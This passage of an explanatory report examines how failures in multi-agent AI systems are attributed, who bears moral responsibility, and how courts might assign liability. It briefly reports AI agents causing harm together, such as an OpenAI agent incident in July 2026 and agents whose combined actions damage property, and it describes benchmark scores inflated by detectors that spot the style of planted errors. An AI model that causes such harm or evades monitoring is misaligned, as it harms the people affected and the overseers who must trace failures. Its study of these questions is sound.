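Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by causing the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, contains 12,326 failures made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then adding an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset includes only runs in which the added error turned success into failure, which is good evidence that the error caused the failure. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

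Planted errors can also be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested models on 311 of these runs, in which an agent played a text game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the planted error in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A simple program that used only the words in each step found it in all 311. The program could not compare a step with earlier events, so it must have detected the style of the planted text.

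In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the dataset's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which would not help find the error in an ordinary log.

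These scores are much higher than the 30% in TraceElephant, but better models are probably not the main reason, since the older GPT-4.1 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5. AFTraj, another dataset in Xu and Gao's audit, includes both planted errors and mistakes that agents made on their own. DeepSeek V4 Pro located 63.9% of the planted errors and GPT-4.1 located 48.1%. Both located 54.5% of the natural mistakes, but there were only 55 of these, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the models.

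Specialised training may help more than using a larger general model. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on replayed runs and planted errors, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the software around it to each other. The adapted system scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro at naming the agent at fault in TraceElephant. The failures in TraceElephant arose naturally, so recognising the style of planted errors cannot explain this gain.

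Models do better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether a failed software task was the agent's fault or the result of a defect in the task itself. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run the code and its tests, reached an agreement score of 0.83 with human labels, compared with 0.93 between the human annotators. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. This question matters for responsibility because it includes whoever set the task, whom most of the other datasets leave out.

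### Systems with no leader and no right answer

The main benchmarks provide little evidence about leaderless systems. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One each have a component in charge, and SWE-Agent is a single agent. The components act one at a time, so the trace is a single ordered list, and the tasks have known answers or tests. Peer agents may act simultaneously and have no assigned roles, in which case the rule about verifiers can't be applied. There may also be no wrong answer to work back from, as in the German petrol markets, where each price could look sensible on its own.

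Some failures have no decisive step. No single correction would have stopped the five equal senders from bringing down the service, but a model required to name a step will still give one. Who&When Pro excludes such cases because it keeps only failures caused by a single planted error. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* finds that most attribution methods still assume one cause for each failure.

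Some tests, however, allow more than one part of the system to be at fault. *POIROT* (2026), in which agents audit one another, includes such tests, and the task in the Aegis dataset is to name every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of Aegis conversations. It scored 50.0% on a common measure that gives partial credit, but a program that always blamed every agent scored 49.2%. An investigator who relied on that measure could wrongly treat "they were all responsible" as a real finding.

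The size of real incidents is another obstacle. In TraceElephant, runs of the two systems with teams average between 20 and 30 calls to a language model, a tiny fraction of the traffic among the OpenAI agents of July 2026. Wijk and colleagues measured how far one agent's influence had spread in that incident by tracing the coordinator's assignments. A benchmark in which the task is to identify a single agent and a single step does not test this.

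## Is anyone morally responsible when no one was at fault?

Even when an investigator correctly identifies the agent and step that led to a failure, it may be unclear who deserves blame. An agent that copies last year's price has made a mistake, but few people would resent it as they might resent a careless colleague. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, had enough control to act differently and could have foreseen roughly what would happen.

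Everyone involved in a harm can have an excuse, and the excuses can rest on different conditions. For example, 100 hospitals might buy a drug through copies of one purchasing agent. Each hospital normally orders 100 boxes a week, and the only supplier has 12,000 in stock. After a rumour of a shortage, every agent orders an extra 100 boxes. Orders reach 20,000, the supplier runs out, and some patients miss their treatment.

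The engineer who wrote the rule about extra orders was working for a single hospital and had no reason to expect that 99 others would adopt it. A purchasing manager at one hospital knew that panic buying could empty the warehouse, but cancelling one extra order would not have changed the outcome, because 19,900 boxes would still have been on order. A pharmacist saw the shortage coming but had no authority over purchases.

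Some of these excuses are weaker than they look. The manager's excuse relies on the but-for test, but under the NESS test the order was a cause, because any 21 of the extra orders were enough to exhaust the stock. The engineer's excuse does not cover whoever later sold the agent to 99 more hospitals without reconsidering the rule.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political scientist, described the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. In the drug shortage, a hospital's chief executive may have known nothing about the order, and blaming the entire staff would include the pharmacist. Thompson prefers to judge individuals by what they caused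 and what they willed, and examine each type of excuse separately.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She found it at four levels: no one in a software company makes every decision, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her argument. Machine learning involves even more hands, because one group may choose the data, another may train the model and a third may monitor it, and they often start from a model that a different company built for general use. If the finished system is biased, its developers can blame the original model, and that model's makers can reply that they never intended it for this purpose.

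Nissenbaum identifies three other barriers to accountability. Developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and companies own software while refusing liability for it. She compares blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting but intends nothing.

Someone may still be to blame in these cases but be hard to identify because many people were involved. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a machine-learning system as a technical problem that people can solve. A responsibility gap exists only if, even after a full investigation, no one meets the conditions for blame, although it seems that someone should answer for the harm.

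### Machines that their makers cannot predict

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines create a gap in responsibility. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine learns as it runs, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle, and Matthias concludes that neither can be responsible for it. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines and thinks traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close the gap. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, widening as people lose direct control.

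The best argument that no one is responsible is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have known. Careful manufacturers would know no more than careless ones about what their machines will eventually learn.

However, as with the late delivery, people can often foresee a type of harm without foreseeing a particular case. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that should be right 94% of the time. Its developers cannot know which patients it will misdiagnose, but they can expect about 60 errors in every 1,000 cases. They can arrange second opinions or decide not to release the program, and if they do release it, it is fair to ask them to justify the risk. OpenAI could not have predicted each message its agents would post in July 2026, but that does not excuse inadequate monitoring, because unpredictable behaviour is one of the main reasons to monitor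 agents.

Sometimes a system causes a kind of harm that no one could reasonably have expected, even though people had good reason to use it and handled it with care. Some philosophers deny that even these cases leave a troubling gap in responsibility. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding an explanation or correcting behaviour, and that people can adapt these practices to machines. If a purchasing agent orders too much, its owner can examine its records, restrict its powers or retrain it. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to prevent a repetition, but less so for the family of a patient harmed by such a system, who may want somebody to understand what they did and be sorry for it.

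Peter Königs asked in 2022 exactly when responsibility gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. One could develop his challenge by arguing that if a risk was unreasonable, whoever took it is to blame, so there is no gap. If the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident, and people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. The main objection is that organisations can benefit from arranging work so that no employee ever knows enough to deserve blame, and harm that regularly recurs because of such an arrangement is not much like an accident.

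### Three honest reviewers

An organisation can also make a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether a product has been properly tested and whether it is legal. The company ships the product if a majority says yes to each question.

| | Tested? | Legal? | Should it ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
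| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The product ships, although a direct vote would have stopped it by two to one. Suppose all three reviewers answered carefully and honestly, but the product then injures some customers. B and C can say they were against shipping it. A was in favour, but can point to a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses in detail the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a group decision that no member supports. Three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker says no to a different question and yes to the other two, so a majority says yes to every question and the pay cut goes ahead, although all three oppose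 it. Pettit concludes that the workers' families can blame the group but none of its members.

Pettit and Christian List use such cases to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. If the reviewers voted on all three columns of the table, the majority would call the product tested and legal but refuse to ship it, contradicting the company's own rule. To be consistent, the company must sometimes adopt a view that most of its reviewers reject. List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. A company with working procedures can meet all three conditions.

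The best argument for holding a company responsible for a decision when no individual was at fault is practical. Pettit warns that if nobody has to answer for such decisions, members can organise a group to serve their own interests and escape responsibility. Blaming the company gives it a reason to change its procedures. The main objection is that a company cannot feel guilt, and any punishment falls on its shareholders and staff, many of whom had nothing to do with the decision. Blaming the company can also protect the manager who chose the voting rule, unless investigators examine that manager's conduct separately.

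Group agency also requires an organisation. The 100 hospitals have no common procedure for making decisions, and neither do the German petrol stations. OpenAI does, so on this view it can be responsible as a group for the attack of July 2026.

### When nobody had a better option

Braham and van Hees doubt that Pettit's workers are blameless. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, were a cause of it under the NESS test and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause. Each worker could have voted no on every question, and so could each reviewer. Both of the reviewers' questions passed by two votes to one, so any reviewer could have stopped the product by changing one yes to no.

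Whether this was a reasonable alternative depends on whether it is ethical to vote tactically. B believes the product has been properly tested and would have had to say that it had not. Braham and van Hees are reluctant to expect experts to vote tactically on questions of fact, but find it more acceptable when a vote concerns values or interests. If tactical voting is wrong, then on their account no reviewer is responsible.

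But reviewers can do more than vote. B could have warned the others that they were about to approve a product that two of them opposed. Pettit assumes that his workers could not see where their procedure was leading. That excuse becomes weaker each time a group uses the same procedure. Whoever wrote the rule could also have added a final vote on whether to ship.

Braham and van Hees's later paper *Voids or Fragmentation* describes a "responsibility void", an outcome for which none of the individuals is responsible. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because the other place was just as likely to be wrong. However, if one also considers their earlier failure to agree on a place, the void seems to disappear, as it does in the late delivery case.

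Braham and van Hees's treatment of shared pastures suggests who is responsible in the hospital case. If herders ruin a pasture by keeping too many animals, each one who contributed is responsible, even though one herder's restraint would not have saved it. The exception is a herder who could not reasonably have kept fewer, for example because his family would have starved. By the same reasoning, every purchasing manager who knew about the panic buying and placed an extra order is responsible, unless skipping it would have left patients without the drug, since the manager then had no reasonable alternative.

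The choice of test can create a responsibility gap where most people would see none. Jiang and Naumov's test holds someone responsible only if they had an option that would have prevented the outcome whatever others did. They apply it to US states where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible by this test, because neither could have prevented the execution alone. Braham and van Hees's account seems to give the better answer, that both are responsible, because each could have supported clemency and would then not have been a cause of the death.

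Braham and van Hees also prove that voids are hard to eliminate. If a decision has at least three possible outcomes and no one person can force any of them, some combination of choices and beliefs must produce either a void or "fragmentation", where people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits its votes equally among two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not of a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

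This theorem does not show that voids are common. A procedure can avoid them if it allows fragmentation. Braham and van Hees often consider fragmentation harmless because people played different parts. But investigators may then have to argue about which features of the outcome matter most.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go much further. They present a theorem that when AI agents in certain systems become autonomous enough, no acceptable division of responsibility among individuals exists. An acceptable division must satisfy four axioms:

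- Attributability: a person or AI agent can have a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: no share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given that individual's action and what it knew at the time.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share must reach a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

Their measure of an agent's autonomy is the probability that it acts outside the range its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the proportion of its beliefs that are independent of the supervisor's. In a hospital example, these values are 0.25 and 0.70 for a program that recommends treatments, so its autonomy score is 0.175. The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence one another, as when a doctor acts on a program's advice and the results feed back into the program. A loop's autonomy is the lowest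 autonomy score among its AI agents.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if a loop's autonomy is 0.7, none of its members can foresee the outcome with a probability above 0.3. In a loop of three, the Foreseeability Bound then limits the shares to 90% in total. Attributability prevents anyone outside the loop from taking the other 10%, so the division cannot be complete. For a loop with *n* members, the conflict begins when autonomy exceeds

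1 − 1/*n*,

the threshold that they call the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The conflict involves only three of the axioms, and Non-Vacuity is not needed.

Their hospital example is far below the threshold, while an imaginary trading firm, with an autonomy of 0.621 and a loop of three, is just under it. Systems without a loop that includes both people and AI agents are exempt, however autonomous their agents are. The proof also assumes that each AI agent mixes what a human would want with a policy of its own, that the pattern of influence stays fixed, and that effects fade as they travel around the loop. This last assumption may exclude runaway feedback like the Flash Crash's.

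The Foreseeability Bound is the weakest of the four axioms. Suppose a man drives dangerously, knowing that he has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and he hits someone. No one else contributed. The Foreseeability Bound limits his responsibility to 1%, but Completeness requires 100%, so the axioms conflict in a case with one person, no AI and no loop. They conflict because the Foreseeability Bound treats the probability of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it, whereas most people would say that the driver is fully to blame because he knowingly took the risk.

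This example also casts doubt on the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below it, but they assume that the probabilities the members could foresee add up to at least 1, which need not be true when a harm is unlikely. The argument above the threshold has a problem when a harm is very likely, because people can foresee such a harm even if they cannot predict what each agent will do. If a loop of unpredictable trading agents loses money on 99 days out of 100, its manager can expect a loss tomorrow.

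Other features of the model limit what it implies for real organisations. Its proof assumes that no one outside the loop affects the outcome, which would be false of a manager who gives the loop its instructions. The model also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. In the hospital example, the loop contains one doctor and two programs, so dividing responsibility equally would satisfy Completeness but assign two-thirds of it to software. Anyone who agrees with Nissenbaum about the bullet would say that most of the responsibility was still unassigned.

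Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, which gives a positive number only above the threshold. They say the experiments check the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems. Testing that would require measuring the autonomy of agents in actual use.

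Even if the proof were sound, it would rule out only divisions that satisfy all the axioms. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs a causal link to the outcome. One can also reject Completeness. Braham and van Hees cite the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who argued against treating responsibility as shares of a fixed sum. If two people plan a murder together, each can be fully to blame for it, and adding a third does not make the first two less guilty.

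### Responsibility without blame

Luciano Floridi proposed in 2016 that responsibility need not depend on fault. He was writing about networks of people and programs whose acts are morally neutral on their own but together produce something good or bad. By default, every participant whose act helped cause the result would be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. In the drug shortage, this would include each hospital, the company that sold the agent and probably the supplier. Floridi borrowed the idea partly from legal rules that impose liability without fault.

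The advantage is that nobody can ignore the joint result by pointing out that their own part was harmless. A hospital that knows it must answer for any shortage has reason to ask what the other 99 are ordering. The main objection is that the rule treats very different contributors alike, so a small clinic that bought one extra box would be as responsible as the company that sold the agent. Shared responsibility can also have little effect in practice. Jiang and Naumov warn that when several parties are responsible, each may blame the others or wait for someone else to act.

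Iris Marion Young focused on what people should do next. Her main example was the clothing industry, where shoppers, brands and factory owners can all follow accepted rules and still sustain terrible working conditions. She argued that everyone who helps maintain such an arrangement shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame for it. How much someone should do depends on their power to change the arrangement, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

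These criteria identify people whom a search for fault might miss. The company that sold the purchasing agent has the most power, because it can change the rule at all 100 hospitals with one update, and it also profits from the sales. The hospitals have a strong interest in a solution and could agree to share their stocks. The only German petrol station owner to give up pricing software might lose money, but a supplier whose software sets prices at rival stations could change the software for all of them.

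The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too easily. Someone who has a duty to help change an arrangement and does nothing for years seems to deserve blame. Young's view seems more convincing with that correction. Even if the company might be blameless for the first shortage, it is at fault for the second if it knows what happened and leaves the rule unchanged.

### Blaming the nearest person

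People may still want someone to blame, and they may choose the wrong person. John Danaher warned in 2016 that when a robot causes harm and nobody deserves punishment, the public's wish for punishment could lead to scapegoating. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person wrongly blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

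One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but pilots who rely on automation get less practice at flying by hand and must take over just when conditions are unusually difficult.

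In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) link this kind of misplaced blame to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a human prompt at each step, while philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles. Medsker and Virmani argue that confusing the two meanings hides the people who set a system's goals and permissions. It also hides the data annotators, content moderators and junior operators who correct the system's mistakes, often on short contracts, and may face liability when it fails.

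The nearest person can be at fault, however. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators criticised the driver but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers inadequately. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but the driver's fault did not remove the company's.

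One way to check whether the right person is being blamed is to ask how much time, information and authority that person had. Suppose one of the hospitals had required an employee to approve every order its agent placed, and the agent placed 400 in an eight-hour day. The employee would have had 72 seconds for each order. If the employee could see only that hospital's orders, even careful checking would not have shown that 99 other hospitals were also buying extra. The employee would have approved the orders, but someone else would have decided to make one person check 400 a day without the information needed to judge them.

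## Who is legally liable for harm caused by several systems together?

A court can order a company to pay for harm even if nobody deserves moral blame. To do so, the court needs a legal rule that makes that company bear the loss and enough evidence that the rule applies. When several companies' agents cause harm together, the court may lack either one.

Srinivasan describes the basic problem in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. An agent built by company X hands work to one built by Y, which calls one built by Z, and their interaction causes harm. Suppose a gallery asks X's agent to cut the electricity bill for its picture storage room. X's agent relaxes the humidity setting and passes the rest of the job to Y's agent, which moves most of the dehumidifier's work to the night, when power is cheap. Y's agent then calls Z's, which slows the fans.

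Humidity in the store is normally 50%, and each change adds five percentage points. The paintings can tolerate up to 62%. Any two changes would raise the humidity only to 60%, but all three raise it to 65% and cause €900,000 of damage. Nobody at X, Y or Z chose this combination of agents.

### What the gallery would have to prove

The gallery's simplest claim may be under its contract with X. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for example at one year's fees. If the gallery pays X €12,000 a year, such a cap could leave it with €888,000 of the loss. The gallery has no contract with Y or Z, and may not know they were involved.

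To win a negligence claim, the gallery must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Y and Z can each argue that their agent's change was safe by itself and that they didn't know about the others. The case against X is stronger because X built an agent that recruits others and could have made it check the humidity after each change. But few courts have considered how much testing is reasonable for combinations that form only at run time.

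Causation is easy to establish if the records are complete, because the paintings would have survived if any one of the changes had not been made. If nobody logged the settings, the gallery can prove that the humidity rose but not whose agents raised it. Liability also depends on the type of loss. If the agents had instead wasted €900,000 on bad purchases, many courts would have rejected a negligence claim against Y or Z, because strangers generally owe each other no duty to prevent purely financial loss.

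Under strict product liability, the gallery does not have to prove carelessness, but it must still identify a defective product. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

Under the US component-parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial part in integrating it. That would protect Y and Z if their agents work properly alone. Srinivasan doubts that the doctrine fits X, because it assumes that somebody chose the components in advance. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" a product whose parts its agent picked while running. It could reasonably hold that X did, because X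 designed how its agent picks them, but the gallery could not count on this.

### Uncertain and overlapping causes

Courts have relaxed the rules of proof in several older cases. Suppose the paintings could tolerate only 58% humidity, so any two changes would ruin them. No single change would then pass the but-for test, although each would be a cause under the NESS test. US courts have often allowed claims in similar situations. In 1920, Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a railway could be liable for a fire that had merged with another, even if the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway.

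In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. Each hunter was about 50% likely to have fired it, so neither would have been liable under the usual rule, which requires proof that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The California Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could. German law has a similar rule in section 830 of its Civil Code.

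This would help the gallery if one agent alone had ruined the paintings and nobody could tell which. But both hunters had been careless, and the court shifted only the burden of proving causation. The gallery would first have to show that X, Y and Z were all negligent, which is the part of its case with the least evidence.

Judith Sindell developed tumours many years after her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not find out which of them had made her mother's. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug she was exposed to. For a loss of €900,000, a company with 30% of the market would pay €270,000.

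Market share was a reasonable substitute for proof because DES was the same drug, with the same risk, whoever made it. The three agents did different jobs, so their sales don't measure how much each contributed to the damage. The method would suit a case in which several companies sold copies of one freely available agent and nobody could tell whose copy had failed. Even then, a court might reject it, because many US courts have refused to apply it beyond DES.

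### What changes if Z is insolvent

Suppose the gallery wins against all three companies, each is equally responsible, and Z has no money. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own €300,000, so the gallery never recovers Z's share. Under joint and several liability, the gallery can demand the whole €900,000 from X or Y, and the company that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The table assumes that X and Y divide Z's share equally.

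| | Proportionate shares | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| X pays | €300,000 | €450,000 |
| Y pays | €300,000 | €450,000 |
| Z pays | €0 | €0 |
| Gallery loses | €300,000 | €0 |

If Y also became insolvent, the gallery would lose €600,000 under proportionate shares. It would still lose nothing under joint and several liability, because X would pay everything.

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a minor contributor. If Y were only 5% responsible, its proportionate share would be €45,000, but it might have to pay the full €900,000 if no other company had money. The usual justification is that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of another wrongdoer's insolvency before the injured party does. A company that has done nothing wrong and is not strictly liable owes nothing under either rule.

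Legislators have often compromised. Since 1986, defendants in California have generally been jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as repair bills, but each has owed only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. The damage to the paintings is an economic loss, so a gallery in California could usually collect the full amount from any one company it proved was at fault.

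### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

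X therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that its agent recruited Y's agent on its own initiative. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the combination, or that Y and Z were more at fault. The gallery must still prove its claim. Under the existing rule, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care.

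Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. This seems less serious than she suggests, because the wording covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. It probably bars all three companies from using the defence, and also the gallery if somebody sues it. However, AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

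The banned argument had already failed in at least one case. After Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, the airline told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A broader European Union reform, Directive 2024/2853, replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under the directive, software is a product, and a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another company developed the agent.

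The gallery cannot use these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. The Directive covers money that an agent loses or wastes only if the loss results from one of these kinds of damage. ActuIA contrasts this with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive after the break-in of July 2026 either, because it is a company.

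Suppose the same three agents had controlled the humidity in a private collector's house and ruined paintings worth €900,000. The collector could claim compensation, and several of the Directive's rules would help.

Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it. An agent that is safe alone can therefore be defective if it fails when used with others and its maker should have expected that use. Under the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Both points weaken the defence that every agent worked properly by itself.

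The Directive also covers components, which can include software or a digital service that is merely connected to a product. If a component is defective and the product's manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection, that manufacturer is liable along with the component's maker. The Directive gives the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the owner has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable as well.

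X's position is similar, because it sells an agent designed to connect to other companies' agents. Courts have not yet decided whether designing an agent to choose its own partners counts as consenting to every partner it chooses. If it does, X is liable for defects in Y's and Z's agents as well as in its own; otherwise, the collector has to prove a separate case against each company.

The answer also affects how much the collector has to prove. Normally a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to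 benefit from this second presumption. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

If one of the three agents was defective but nobody can tell which, each has a one-in-three chance of being the defective one, which a court would hardly consider likely. But if Y's and Z's agents are components of X's product, that product was defective whichever agent failed, and the collector can claim from X.

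Companies liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally, so the collector would lose nothing if Z were insolvent. X could not rely on a clause in its contract with the collector limiting X's liability. Even if Z is solvent, X may be unable to recover Z's share, because a manufacturer that integrates a small company's software can agree not to reclaim money from that company. X could then owe the collector €900,000 and have no right to ask Z for €300,000.

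Companies have several defences. Y can escape liability as a component maker by proving that the defect came from the design of X's product or from X's instructions. X can try to prove that the best scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be difficult if a trial run of the three agents would have exposed the rise in humidity, even if nobody could have predicted it by examining each agent separately. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a volunteer who had written Z's agent would owe nothing.

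### National laws that are late

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the Directive apply a day earlier, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The old rules still apply to earlier products. However, an update or continued learning that substantially modifies an AI system can make it a new product, so an agent first sold in 2025 may come under the new rules.

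Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

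A claimant normally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. If Austria misses the deadline, an Austrian collector would have to use existing Austrian law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording permits. The collector might also be able to sue the state for losses caused by the delay.

National laws will differ even once they are all in force. Covington (2025), in an August 2026 update, reports that the Finnish draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and several other countries chose to keep it. The German and Slovak drafts left out the special rule on agreements with small software companies. Germany's government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals might make it easier to obtain the presumptions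 for complex cases, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

### The withdrawn liability law and the AI Act

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the gallery. It would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, and that this had probably influenced what an AI system did, courts would in many cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's action. The gallery would still have had to prove that the agent's action damaged the paintings, so missing logs could have defeated this claim too.

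The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

The AI Act imposes duties along the supply chain. Companies that provide general-purpose models must give documentation to those who build systems with them. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, can become subject to the provider's duties.

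Even with these duties, there is still a case for a liability law, because the AI Act gives the gallery no right to compensation. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the fine does not go to the victim. The written agreements also depend on the provider knowing its suppliers in advance, whereas X's agent found Y's agent while running. An agent that controls a dehumidifier would probably not count as high-risk under the Act.

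The Act can still help some claimants indirectly. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. One such breach is failing to equip a product to keep legally required logs. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, a claimant cannot base the presumption on a breach of those duties.

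### Pricing algorithms and competition law

The law treats high prices differently from property damage. Sellers may normally charge as much as they like and respond to each other's public prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits price-fixing only if the firms have an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires an agreement or at least a "concerted practice", meaning that the firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing.

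Firms that collude on prices are liable even if they use software to do it. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices and used software to keep to them. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told the agencies using it that discounts would be capped at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

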